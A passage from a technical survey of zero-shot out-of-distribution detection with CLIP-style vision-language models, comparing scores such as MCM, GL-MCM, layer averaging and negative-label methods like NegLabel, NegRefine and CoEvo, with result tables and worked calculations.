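(1 / (K − 1)) × Σ (s_second − sᵢ) < δ

where s_second is the second-highest similarity and the sum leaves out the best label. Some δ always satisfies this, because cosine similarities can't exceed 1 or fall below −1. The assumption is informative only when δ is small.

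Let λ be the threshold for MCM and λ₀ the threshold for the raw cosine. The theorem states that MCM's false positive rate is no higher than the raw cosine's whenever the temperature is above

T = λ(K − 1)(λ₀ + δ − s_second) / (Kλ − 1)

The proof uses the inequality exp(x) ≥ 1 + x to show that any unknown input with an MCM score above λ has a best similarity above s_second − δ + τ(K − 1/λ) / (K − 1). If τ > T, this bound exceeds λ₀, so every unknown input that MCM accepts would also pass the raw cosine threshold.

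To check the bound on real data, Ming and colleagues took 100 ImageNet classes as known and plant photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife pictures, as unknown. From plots of the scores they estimated λ₀ at 0.26, δ at 0.03, s_second at 0.23 and λ at 0.011. This gives

T = 0.011 × 99 × 0.06 / (1.1 − 1) ≈ 0.65

They use a temperature of 1, so the condition holds. But the denominator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, which makes T sensitive to λ. If λ were 0.0105, the denominator would be 0.05 and T would be about 1.25, so the theorem would no longer cover a temperature of 1. The guarantee fails once λ falls to about 0.0106, and λ could be that low because the estimate of 0.011 has only two significant digits.

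The second-highest similarity also varies from image to image. If it is 0.19 instead of 0.23 for an unknown input, T rises to about 1.09. Raising the temperature doesn't fix the problem, because it moves all the MCM scores closer to 1/K. The threshold moves with them, so Kλ − 1 shrinks and T rises too. At high temperatures τ cancels out, and the condition is roughly that a known image at the threshold must exceed its own average similarity by more than λ₀ + δ − s_second, which is 0.06 here.

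The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't mean that the softmax hurts. The measurements are better evidence of the softmax's effect. In the same test, a softmax at temperature 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points compared with the raw cosine, and a temperature of 10 did about as well.

### Results from 2022

Ming and colleagues mainly used CLIP-B/16, a medium-sized version of CLIP that divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For the ImageNet-1k test, the known inputs were the 50,000 validation images from all 1,000 classes. The unknown inputs were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from the SUN and Places collections, and close-ups of textures, all from categories outside ImageNet. Across these four sets, MCM averaged an AUROC of 90.77% and an FPR95 of 42.74%. FPR95 ranged from 30.9% on the plants to 57.8% on the textures. Without the softmax,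 the average FPR95 was 69.08%.

A larger model, CLIP-L/14, reduced FPR95 to 38.17%. Averaging the text embeddings of five prompts, such as "A blurry photo of a {label}." and "A photo of many {label}.", lowered it further to 35.23%. These five prompts worked slightly better than the 80 that OpenAI wrote for ImageNet. The system can average the embeddings in advance, so the extra prompts add no computation when it classifies an image.

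The paper also compares MCM with a score that uses only images. This score represents each known class by the average embedding of its example images, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new image to the nearest average. This distance counts a deviation as larger if the known images vary little in that direction. With CLIP's own image encoder, the image-only score had an AUROC of 73.14% on ImageNet-1k, well below MCM's 90.77%, even though MCM used no example images.

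Ming and colleagues ran their hard test with ten ImageNet classes as known and 20 similar ones as unknown, and again with the two sets swapped. They also used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The unknown inputs were the same kinds of background without a bird. The trained classifier in this table uses the largest softmax probability as its score.

| Known / unknown | MCM FPR95 | Mahalanobis FPR95 | Trained classifier FPR95 |
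|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 / ImageNet-20 | 5.00% | 78.32% | 9.38% |
| ImageNet-20 / ImageNet-10 | 12.91% | 43.03% | 12.51% |
| Waterbirds / backgrounds | 5.87% | 2.21% | 39.57% |

MCM does well throughout, though the image-only score is better on Waterbirds. The trained classifier had probably learned to associate backgrounds with birds.

Telling the known classes in ImageNet-10 from the unknown ones in ImageNet-20 is less hard than it sounds, because many of the pairs are easy to tell apart. The ten known classes include a Siamese cat, a garbage truck and a container ship, and the unknown ones include a starfish, a balloon and a space shuttle. Some pairs are closer, such as the unknown timber wolf and the known Swiss mountain dog.

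### Why narrow label lists are easy

MCM did best with label lists that cover a single subject. The table gives the average FPR95 over the same plants, scenes and textures, wherever Ming and colleagues report it.

| Known classes | MCM | Raw cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Oxford-Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 1.70% | 0.14% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 1.86% | 2.37% |
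| CUB-200 (bird species) | 7.09% | Not reported |
| ImageNet-10 | 0.33% | 2.22% |
| ImageNet-20 | 2.60% | 13.93% |
| ImageNet-100 | 32.58% | Not reported |
| ImageNet-1k | 42.74% | 69.08% |

The variety of the labels matters as well as their number. CUB-200, whose classes are all birds, has twice as many classes as ImageNet-100 but less than a quarter of its FPR95. A kitchen or a brick wall has little in common with any bird, but is more likely to match something in a broad list by accident. ImageNet's 1,000 labels, for example, include honeycomb, spider web and chain-link fence, which resemble quite a few textures.

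The figure of 0.08% for Stanford Cars therefore shows that CLIP can tell cars from far unknowns such as leaves. None of the unknown images was chosen to show a car model missing from the list, which is the kind of unknown that a system for identifying cars would most often encounter.

On these narrow lists the softmax adds little and sometimes does harm. A photograph of a cat matches all the cat breeds fairly well, so its average similarity rises along with its highest, and the difference between them shrinks. The raw cosine still reflects how close the picture is to pet labels in general. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found the same pattern with a wider range of unknown inputs. FPR95 was 1.8% for the highest raw similarity and 4.9% for MCM on CUB-200, and 3.6% and 7.0% on Food-101. On ImageNet-1k MCM did better, with 51.1% against 60.0% for raw similarity.

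A developer with a narrow list should therefore try the raw cosine before assuming that MCM is better. If the likely unknowns also belong to the subject, such as unlisted cat breeds, neither set of results offers much guidance, because those images will have a high raw cosine too.

### Scenes with several objects

CLIP represents a whole photograph with one embedding, which mixes everything in the picture. Most of ImageNet's pictures of stretchers also show people, which moves the embedding away from "stretcher". MCM may then reject an image even though it contains a known object.

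Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, add a score for parts of the image. CLIP-B/16 divides a photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, and the model's final projection can map each of the 196 patches into the same space as the text. The system applies the softmax over the labels to every patch and takes the highest share found anywhere in the grid. The final score is

GL-MCM = MCM + w × (highest patch score)

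where w is a weight that the user chooses. The patch score is poor on its own, with an FPR95 of 73.6% on ImageNet. A large object extends over many patches, none of which shows all of it, and an unknown image has 196 chances to match something by accident. Combining the two scores works better than either, as the table shows. In the known images from MS-COCO and Pascal-VOC, two collections of everyday scenes, objects from one known class appear alongside at least one unknown object.

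| Known images | Weight w | MCM FPR95 | GL-MCM FPR95 | MCM AUROC | GL-MCM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.5 | 42.7% | 35.3% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| MS-COCO | 1 | 74.0% | 62.2% | 85.6% | 87.9% |
| Pascal-VOC | 1 | 38.9% | 31.1% | 92.9% | 93.8% |

Temperature also affects the patch score. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 raised FPR95 on ImageNet from 35.3% to 50.7%. Scoring an image took about 32 milliseconds instead of 19.

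Choosing the weight w means deciding what counts as known. For a photograph of a dog next to a frog, a high w favours acceptance because some patch matches "dog" well, and a low w favours rejection unless the dog dominates the picture. A high w would probably suit a photo-sorting app better. Neither setting helps the camera that looks for foreign objects on a conveyor belt, because GL-MCM measures only evidence of listed objects.

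### Using intermediate layers

CLIP-B/16's image encoder has 12 layers, and MCM uses only the output of the last. Earlier layers respond more to colours and textures, and later ones to whole objects. Meza De la Jara and colleagues apply CLIP's final projection to the output of every layer, compute an MCM score for each, and average the scores of a few selected layers. They always include the last layer because the others usually perform worse on their own.

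The method selects layers without using any unknown images. It computes the averaged scores of unlabelled known images for many combinations of layers and chooses the combination whose scores are most concentrated, because a tight cluster of known scores should be easier to separate from those of unknown images. The selection takes about 50 seconds. On ImageNet-1k, it lowered FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%.

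The gain is uneven. FPR95 on textures fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, as expected if early layers detect textures, but on the SUN scenes it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. With the larger CLIP-L/14, the average hardly changed, from 37.2% to 37.1%. The benefits were also less reliable for SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, so the method may depend on features of the smaller CLIP models.

The best layers also differ from image to image. In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) train a small network to choose a combination of layers for each image, using four examples of every known class and about 5,000 web pictures of other things. Their FPR95 on ImageNet-1k is 18.9%, but the method needs these images as well as the label list. Choosing from the same combinations with knowledge of which test images were unknown would reach 7.1%, so the layers evidently contain a good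 deal of information that a fixed average doesn't use.

In *CLASP*, Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) question the selection rule because, on medical images, they found only a weak link between concentrated scores for the known labels and good rejection of unknown classes. They also object to keeping only the highest similarity in each layer, since two images can have the same maximum but match the other prompts quite differently.

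CLASP starts with the last layer and ranks the others by how much new information their similarities to the prompts add about the image. It adds layers in that order until the next one contributes nothing that stays stable when parts of the data are left out. It then combines all the similarities from the chosen layers with a 32-number summary of their image embeddings, and fits a single Gaussian distribution to unlabelled known images. An image's rejection score is its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of that distribution, and a larger distance means the image is more likely to be unknown.

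Islam and colleagues tested CLASP on tissue slides, chest X-rays and brain scans with two versions of CLIP trained on medical data. These are AUROC figures for one of them, UniMed-CLIP, with two prompts for the X-rays:

| Test | MCM | Image-only Mahalanobis | CLASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, near unknowns | 47.3% | 80.5% | 87.5% |
| Chest X-rays with other findings | 54.2% | 62.0% | 66.4% |
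| Chest X-rays of children | 46.8% | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| Brain scans with tumours | 38.9% | 51.6% | 99.97% |

Several of these comparisons are unfairly favourable to CLASP. The tissue test has only one known class, which ten prompts describe in synonyms. MCM then measures which synonym fits best, so a result near chance is unsurprising. With BiomedCLIP, the other medical model, the image-only distance scored higher than CLASP on this test, at 73.0% against 70.6%. The scans of healthy brains and tumours came from different datasets, so the score may partly reflect differences in how the scans were made.

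By the label-list standard, the X-rays of children are not clearly unknown, because either label, "normal" or "pneumonia", can be correct for a child. Rejecting them may be prudent if doctors have validated the system only on adults, but the reason would be the type of image rather than a missing label. The row for X-rays with other findings does test unlisted classes, and CLASP reaches just 66.4% there. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that such cases remain difficult.

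### Current results with known labels only

In September 2026, De la Jara and colleagues still used MCM and GL-MCM as baselines on ImageNet-1k, with the same four sets of far unknowns as Ming and colleagues. Meza De la Jara and colleagues had tested near unknowns from NINCO and SSB-Hard, two collections chosen to resemble ImageNet's classes. The table combines both sets of results for CLIP-B/16.

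| Score | Images needed | Far FPR95 | Far AUROC | Near FPR95 | Near AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 42.7% | 90.8% | 85.1% | 68.1% |
| GL-MCM | None | 35.3% | 91.5% | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| Fixed layer average | Unlabelled known images | 30.7% | 93.5% | 74.8% | 75.7% |

SeTAR, which simplifies some of CLIP's weight matrices, lowers GL-MCM's far FPR95 to 33.1%. The 2026 comparison lists it among the training-free methods, although De la Jara and colleagues note that it needs labelled data. The best of these results from class labels alone is therefore GL-MCM's 35.3%.

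The known images in these tests are ordinary photographs from ImageNet. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced them with three variants of the dataset, including one of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and reports that MCM performed significantly worse. A user who wants a drawing of a dog to count as a dog should expect more wrong rejections than in the standard tests.

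Near unknowns are the more serious weakness. At a threshold that keeps 95% of known images, even the fixed layer average accepts about three-quarters of near-unknown images. Newer encoders help only modestly. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* reports that MCM's FPR95 on SSB-Hard was between 79% and 89% with CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. An unlisted class that resembles a listed one often has a high similarity to that label, well above the average, and a score based only on the known labels has no better-fitting label to compare it with.

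## Adding labels that stand for the unknown

If the label list is {husky, poodle}, a photograph of a wolf will match "husky" well. Adding "wolf" would help, as long as the system treats a match with "wolf" as a reason to reject the image. A text label used this way is called a negative label, and the system never returns it as an answer. Negative labels are hard to choose without knowing what the unknown inputs will be.

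### From true names to generated captions

In the earliest version for CLIP, Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2021) avoided this difficulty by giving the model the true names of the unknown classes along with the known labels. Their paper, *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the share of softmax probability that went to the known labels as the rejection score.

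*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* repeated this on ImageNet-1k with the usual far unknowns: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. At the original temperature of 1, FPR95 was 64.2%. It fell to 14.7% at 0.01, because the lower temperature magnifies small differences between similarities. Developers rarely have the true names of the unknown classes, so these figures are mainly useful for comparison with methods that have to guess them.

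ZOC, which Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a captioning model trained on the MS-COCO photographs to generate candidate labels separately for each image, then adds them to the known labels. The added labels can cause the system to reject images of known classes. For example, if the captioning model generates "dog" for an Alaskan malamute, that label competes with the correct one.

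NegLabel's developers rebuilt ZOC for ImageNet-1k with newer tools, using LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, to describe each picture and ChatGPT to remove words that resembled the known labels. Its FPR95 was still 85.2%, against 43.9% for MCM in the same comparison. This is only one reconstruction, and NegLabel competes with ZOC, but the problem with synonyms would affect any captioner.

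### How NegLabel chooses and uses its labels

NegLabel uses the same large set of words for every image. It starts with the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, embeds each in the same prompt template as the known labels, and keeps the 10,000 least like the known labels. To rank a candidate word w, it computes the distance −cos(w, y) to every known label y and takes the 5th percentile of those distances. With 1,000 known labels, this is roughly the distance to the 50th closest one.

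The percentile stops a few unusual known labels from ruling out useful words. The exact choice makes little difference. FPR95 on ImageNet-1k was 25.4% with the 5th percentile, 26.8% with the closest label and 25.6% with the median. However, the rule also allows a word that is very close to a few known labels if it is far from the rest.

The score is the known labels' total share of the softmax over both sets:

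S = Σ_known exp(sᵢ / τ) / (Σ_known exp(sᵢ / τ) + Σ_negative exp(sⱼ / τ))

These examples use a temperature τ of 0.01. The husky that matched three of 100 known labels at 0.30 scored only 0.33 with MCM. Adding 100 negative labels that it matches at 0.20 gives it a NegLabel score of 0.998, because the numerator includes all three known matches. The unknown image that matched one known label at 0.25 scored 0.60 with MCM. If it also matches one of the negative labels at 0.28, its NegLabel score is 0.07.

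With the sum, NegLabel can accept an image that CLIP has misclassified, an error that AUROC and FPR95 don't measure. One ImageNet photograph shows a husky in a shark costume, and CLIP labels it "great white shark". NegLabel accepts the picture because both names are known labels, so the user gets a confident wrong answer. The sum also isn't clearly better than using only the highest-scoring known label in the numerator. Without grouping, the sum gave a slightly better AUROC than the maximum (93.8% against 93.5%) but a slightly worse FPR95 (28.2% against 27.5%).

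Grouping reduces the effect of accidental matches. The system divides the 10,000 negative labels into 100 groups of 100, computes the score with each group separately and averages the results. Suppose a known image matches its own label at 0.30, one negative label at 0.32 and every other label at 0.20. Scored against all 10,000 negative labels at once, it gets about 0.11. With grouping, the accidental match lowers only one of the 100 scores, and the average is about 0.99. Grouping also raises the score of an unknown image that matches only one negative label, so it helps only if unknown images usually match more than one. Grouping lowered FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%.

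Mining takes a few minutes on one graphics card, and the extra comparisons add about a millisecond per image.

### Why more labels eventually stop helping

The NegLabel paper explains why many labels help with a simplified model. Each negative label either matches an image or doesn't, and the system rejects images that match too many. Every known image matches each label with probability p₁, every unknown image with a higher probability p₂, and the matches are independent. The number of matches among M labels then follows a binomial distribution, which is close to a normal distribution when M is large.

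To keep 95% of known images, the system sets the limit 1.645 standard deviations above their average count. FPR95 is the share of unknown images below that limit:

FPR95 = Φ((Mp₁ + 1.645 √(Mp₁(1 − p₁)) − Mp₂) / √(Mp₂(1 − p₂)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

For example, if p₁ is 0.010 and p₂ is 0.015, a known image has 10 matches on average with 1,000 labels. The standard deviation is 3.1, so the limit is about 15.2. Unknown images average 15 matches, and about 52% of them fall below the limit. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 150, the limit is about 116, and only 0.3% of unknown images fall below it. The share drops because the gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of labels, M, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of M.

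*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* also reports results on ImageNet-1k for both mined words and words drawn at random from WordNet.

| Negative labels | Model's FPR95 | Measured, mined words | Measured, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 36.14% | 35.69% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 50,000 | Almost 0% | 31.67% | 34.03% |

The values of p₁ and p₂ are only illustrative, but no fixed pair with p₁ below p₂ would produce the rise in FPR95 at 50,000 labels. Mining takes the words farthest from the known labels first, so later additions are closer to those labels and known images match them more often. If p₁ rose to 0.0139 while p₂ stayed at 0.015, the model would give an FPR95 of about 33% with 50,000 labels, close to the measured value. The NegLabel paper gives two reasons for the decline: this shrinking gap, and new words increasingly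 repeating the meaning of earlier ones, so that their matches are no longer independent.

Adding more random words hardly changes FPR95. It should fall towards zero, because the words all come from the same pool and the average probabilities should therefore stay about the same as the set grows. It probably doesn't because images differ in how many words they match. A cluttered photograph of a known object might match 2% of all words, and a plain photograph of an unknown one only 1%. Adding words makes the estimates of those rates more precise but leaves the two images in the wrong order.

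Very small mined sets fail for a different reason. The words least like the known labels are apparently unlike the unknown photographs too, so hardly any of the photographs match them. FPR95 was 99.2% with the 100 most distant words, compared with 45.0% with 100 random words.

The developers also tested the count of matches as a score, treating a similarity of at least 0.25 as a match. With 10,000 labels, FPR95 averaged 61.0%. It ranged from 3.5% on iNaturalist, whose plants the model describes fairly well, to 89.4% on Places, whose scenes it describes very badly.

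### Results on ImageNet and harder pairs

The full score does much better than the count. This table shows FPR95 on ImageNet-1k, except for the last row.

| Unknown images | MCM | NegLabel | True names |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.20% | 1.91% | 1.47% |
| SUN | 38.80% | 20.53% | 7.11% |
| Places | 46.20% | 35.59% | 25.32% |
| Textures | 58.50% | 43.56% | 24.88% |
| Average | 43.93% | 25.40% | 14.69% |
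| Average AUROC | 90.82% | 94.21% | 96.88% |

Part of the gain comes from the prompt. NegLabel uses "The nice {label}.", which did best of eight templates compared on these same test sets. With "A photo of a {label}.", average FPR95 rises from 25.4% to 36.8%, and FPR95 on textures is 72.1%, worse than MCM's. A developer without examples of the unknowns could not choose a template this way, so 25.4% is probably somewhat optimistic for a new task.

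NegLabel is also more robust than MCM to changes in style. When the known images were drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, NegLabel's FPR95 was 20.6% and MCM's was 76.7%. MCM relies on one label standing out, but an unusual rendition is often similar to several labels. NegLabel handles these images better because it adds the similarities together.

The results on harder pairs of classes are mixed.

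| Known / unknown | MCM FPR95 | NegLabel FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 / ImageNet-20 | 6.00% | 5.10% |
| ImageNet-20 / ImageNet-10 | 13.04% | 4.60% |
| ImageNet-10 / ImageNet-100 | 2.50% | 1.68% |
| ImageNet-100 / ImageNet-10 | 60.00% | 40.20% |
| Waterbirds / backgrounds | 14.45% | 9.50% |

The first row shows no clear improvement, because Ming and colleagues had reported 5.00% for MCM on the same pair. The fourth row, with 100 known classes and ten similar unknown ones, is the most informative. NegLabel helps a lot there but still accepts two in five unknown images. Its mining rule removes the words closest to the known labels, which are often the names of near unknowns. Keeping "wolf" would help to reject wolves, but some images of huskies would match it too.

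### How much depends on WordNet naming the test classes

The FPR95 of 1.91% on iNaturalist is almost as good as the result with the true names. NegLabel's developers attribute it to the difference in subject matter between ImageNet, which has many animals and foods, and these iNaturalist images, which show plants. But WordNet also contains many plant names, so the negative labels may include the names of the test classes or of close relatives. Changing the source of the negative labels helps to separate the two explanations. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* reports the results with common English words, and NegLabel's developers report the others.

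| Source of negative labels | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% |
| Large English word list | 3.25% | 25.93% | 43.09% | 50.11% | 30.59% |
| English Wikipedia titles | 20.89% | 36.05% | 47.48% | 86.68% | 47.78% |
| Common English words | 65.43% | 24.22% | 34.83% | 67.75% | 48.06% |
| None (MCM) | 32.20% | 38.80% | 46.20% | 58.50% | 43.93% |

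With common words, FPR95 on iNaturalist rises from 1.91% to 65.43%, about twice that of MCM without negative labels. Results on scene images barely change, presumably because everyday English has words for kitchens and forests but not for most wildflowers. If the difference between plants and animals were enough by itself, common words should have done better. The shorter list also gives mining fewer words to choose from, but that should have hurt the results on scenes too.

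So the result depends heavily on specialised vocabulary. Exact names may not be necessary, since a word for a related plant could attract the same photograph, but the comparison can't show whether they are. Using 10,000 random WordNet words gave 9.11% on iNaturalist, so most of the advantage over MCM comes from WordNet's coverage and a smaller part from the mining rule.

NegLabel's developers consider the overlap fair if the corpus is large enough, and compare it to CLIP having seen relevant images in pretraining. That is reasonable for users, who can download WordNet just as easily. But the 1.91% mainly applies to unknown inputs that the corpus can describe. For a new product or a specialised machine part, the row for common words better indicates the risk. Users can manually add the names of particular unknowns they expect, which the developers also recommend.

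### Negative labels without meaning

Miller and colleagues tested whether negative labels need to mean anything. They generated strings of two to eight random characters, such as "braxl", and rejected an image if one of these matched it better than every known label. The models they tested included ImageBind, which embeds images, text and several other kinds of data in a common space.

When each image's own label is removed and ImageBind can't reject images, it makes 50,000 open-set errors. Adding 2,500 random words to the labels cut these errors to 22,872. But accuracy with the full label list fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because ImageBind also matched some known images to the random words. It lost about 4,200 correct answers, or 11% of its original total.

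A threshold can also remove errors while losing some correct answers, and it needs no extra labels. In the same study, an entropy threshold that kept 95% of ImageBind's correct answers had a precision of 56.3%, leaving roughly 28,300 errors. The random words remove more errors but lose about twice as many correct answers, so they aren't obviously better. A nonsense word probably works as a rough minimum standard for a match. Unlike "wolf", it has no particular connection to the object in the picture.

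### Labels written by language models

Mining leaves out unknown classes that are close to the known ones, but a language model could supply them. EOE, introduced by Cao, Zhong and colleagues in 2024, prompts a language model for classes that might be confused with the known ones. MM-OOD, from *Vision Also You Need*, does this with a model that also accepts images.

For near unknowns, MM-OOD finds the most typical photograph of each known class and asks the model for things that look similar but belong to other categories. Its prompt includes "gray wolf", "black stone" and "red panda" as examples for a husky. This step needs example images of the known classes as well as the label list.

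For unknown classes far from the known ones, showing the model a known image made its suggestions too similar to that image. MM-OOD therefore groups the known classes into broad categories and asks the model to suggest something different from them. An image generator turns the suggestion into a picture, which the model is given before it proposes the final labels. The rejection score is the highest softmax probability among the known labels minus a quarter of the highest among the negative labels.

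| Known / unknown | MCM FPR95 | EOE FPR95 | MM-OOD FPR95 | True names FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 / ImageNet-20 | 5.72% | 7.01% | 3.84% | 0.20% |
| ImageNet-20 / ImageNet-10 | 9.05% | 6.37% | 5.18% | 0.20% |

MM-OOD averages 4.5% on these small tests, close to the 4.9% that NegLabel's developers reported. The near-perfect results with true names suggest that guessing the right labels is the main obstacle, at least when there are few classes.

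The approach works poorly when the list of known classes is long. On ImageNet-1k, MM-OOD's FPR95 was between 57% and 60%, worse than MCM's usual figure of about 43%. Even on narrow lists, the benefit was small. Across lists of birds, cars, dishes and pets, MM-OOD averaged 1.43%, compared with 1.59% for scoring by the highest raw similarity, which needs no generated labels. With bird species as the known classes, replacing the generated labels with random WordNet words raised FPR95 only from 3.9% to 4.3%.

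### Negative labels that overlap the known classes

*NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) examines images of known classes that wrongly match negative labels. One ImageNet photograph of a daisy had a similarity of 0.319 with "daisy" and 0.348 with the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy". NegLabel's percentile rule allows such a label because it is close to very few known labels. Place names cause similar errors. A photograph of a beach that was not taken in Costa Rica had a similarity of 0.315 with "costa rica" and 0.275 with "beach".

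NegRefine uses a language model to clean the list, removing any word the model classifies as a proper noun or as a subcategory of one of the ten most similar known labels. The researchers first tried WordNet's hierarchy but found it unreliable. For example, it puts "african daisy" beside "daisy" instead of under it.

Filtering can't help when both labels are correct. A photograph of a bee on a flower matched "bee" at 0.302 and the negative label "tickseed sunflower" at 0.319. NegRefine joins the two into "bee and tickseed sunflower", which matched at 0.344. The increase suggests that the bee is really there. For a known label y and a negative label n, the system computes

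exp(s(y and n) / τ) / (exp(s(y and n) / τ) + exp(s(n) / τ))

This is 0.5 if adding the known label makes no difference, and about 0.92 for the bee. The system tries all 25 pairings of the top five known labels with the top five negative labels, doubles the highest result and adds it to the NegLabel score. Like GL-MCM's patch score, the adjustment favours accepting an image if any known object is present.

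The test sets also overlap with ImageNet's classes. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check in which 59.5% of sampled Places images and 25.6% of sampled textures could take an ImageNet label, and they found 26.2% for SUN. The figure for iNaturalist was only 2.5%. Some of NegLabel's apparent errors on scenes and textures are therefore correct acceptances.

On four cleaner test sets, average FPR95 was 52.6% for MCM, 35.1% for NegLabel and 30.1% for NegRefine. On the near unknowns in NINCO, one of the four sets, it was 79.3%, 68.7% and 62.0%, so better labels helped, but even NegRefine accepted most of these unknowns.

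In May 2026, *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* proposed a statistical correction that does not need to identify the bad words. It treats the corpus as a mixture in which a share π of the words are similar to known labels and the rest are truly negative. The average weight of the true negatives, where a word's weight is exp(s/τ), is then

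(average over the corpus − π × average over words like the known labels) / (1 − π)

The method estimates the first average from 12,000 typical words in the corpus. It estimates the second from artificial words, which it makes by adding slight noise to the embeddings of the known labels.

Suppose π is 0.5, the value the method uses, and a known image and an unknown image both have a corpus average of 10. If the words similar to the known labels average 14 for the known image, its corrected negative weight is (10 − 7) / 0.5 = 6. If they average 4 for the unknown image, its weight is (10 − 2) / 0.5 = 16, so the correction clearly separates two images that had the same raw evidence for the negative labels.

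Half of WordNet probably doesn't resemble ImageNet's labels, so π is better understood as a setting than as a measurement. The correction lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-1k from 25.4% to 22.4%. It can't add useful words that the corpus lacks, however, and with common English words as the corpus, it reduced the error on iNaturalist from 65.4% to 54.9%, still far above MCM's 32.2%.

### Updating the negative labels during use

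A fixed word list also doesn't use information from images the system has already seen. AdaNeg (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) keeps its word list fixed, but stores the embeddings of images it confidently rejects and compares later images with them. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoEvo, which updates both the stored image embeddings and the words.

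CoEvo first scores an image against the current words and stored images, giving the words 80% of the weight. It compares this score with a threshold that divides the scores so far into two groups, each as compact as possible. If the score is well below the threshold, CoEvo adds the five corpus words closest to the image as new negative labels, and if it is well above, CoEvo adds the five most distant words. It also stores the image's embedding with the label it fits best, keeping up to ten per label. It makes no updates when the score is near the threshold. CoEvo then computes the final score from the updated words and images, giving the images 80% of the weight.

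| Method | Standard far sets, FPR95 | Near sets, FPR95 | Near sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.93% | 79.02% | 60.11% |
| NegLabel | 25.40% | 69.45% | 75.18% |
| AdaNeg | 18.92% | 67.51% | 76.70% |
| CoEvo | 10.22% | 64.64% | 75.37% |

On far unknowns, CoEvo has a lower FPR95 than the 14.7% that the true class names gave, because stored photographs contain details that a name doesn't. Updating only the words lowered FPR95 from 25.0% to 21.8%, and updating only the images lowered it to 17.4%. Results on near unknowns improve much less. The updates also cut the speed from 962 images a second to 408.

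These gains depend on what arrives. The threshold step always divides the scores into two groups, even if every image so far has been known. In that case it could mistake the least typical known images for unknown ones and learn from them. Tang and colleagues varied the mixture of ImageNet and SUN images, with these results for FPR95:

| Known : unknown | NegLabel | AdaNeg | CoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
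| 1 : 100 | 23.00% | 28.00% | 17.00% |
| 1 : 1 | 21.55% | 8.01% | 5.27% |
| 100 : 1 | 19.69% | 17.40% | 14.77% |

Both updating methods do best with equal numbers of known and unknown images. Most of their advantage over NegLabel disappears when unknown images are rare, and AdaNeg does worse than the fixed list when known images are rare. The uneven mixtures contained only 100 images of the rarer kind, so those figures are rough.

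Updating also relies on new unknown inputs resembling earlier ones. All the unknown images in this test were scenes from SUN, so a stored street or kitchen scene was likely to help with the next unknown image. A conveyor-belt camera might record a glove and, months later, a broken bolt, and the glove would help little in recognising the bolt.

CoEvo's early decisions have to be mostly right. If it confidently but wrongly rejects a husky, the nearest words it adds may well be other names for a husky, which will make it more likely to reject the next one. The margin around the threshold reduces this risk but can't catch confident mistakes. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their update rule may work poorly with very noisy or adversarial inputs. Anyone who can submit many images could influence which words the system adds, and so which of other people's photographs it rejects.

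## Training the model to reject, with or without example images

Negative labels have to describe the unknown inputs at least roughly. Negation seems to remove this requirement. If "dog" is on the label list, the system could also compare each photograph with "not a photo of a dog", which ought to match anything that isn't a dog, such as a wolf or a teapot.

### Why "not a photo of a dog" does little

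*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP with negated prompts on a photograph of an elephant. Given a choice between "not a photo of an elephant" and "not a photo of a dog", CLIP gave the first, false caption a softmax share of 1.00, so the word "elephant" affected the result far more than the word "not".

The "not" does affect CLIP's scores. For another picture, which showed neither a dog nor a cat, CLIP gave 71% to "a photo of a dog" and 29% to "a photo of a cat". Adding "not" to the cat prompt raised its share to 66%. That answer happens to be right, but the elephant example suggests that CLIP reacts to the word without applying it to the rest of the sentence.

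Nie and colleagues suspect that CLIP handles negation poorly because of how it was trained, and cite earlier research in which similar models treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. Captions also usually describe what a picture shows and seldom mention what is missing, so training on them probably did little to teach CLIP negation. If an image's similarity to "not a photo of a dog" rises and falls with its similarity to "a photo of a dog", comparing the two gives very little information about whether the image shows a dog.

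### CLIPN and the second text encoder

In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model to handle negated captions. CLIPN keeps CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged and adds a second text encoder, which starts as a copy of the first. The new encoder receives negated captions, such as "a photo without {caption}". In the better version, 16 learned vectors replace the word embeddings of the negating words, so they need not correspond to any real words.

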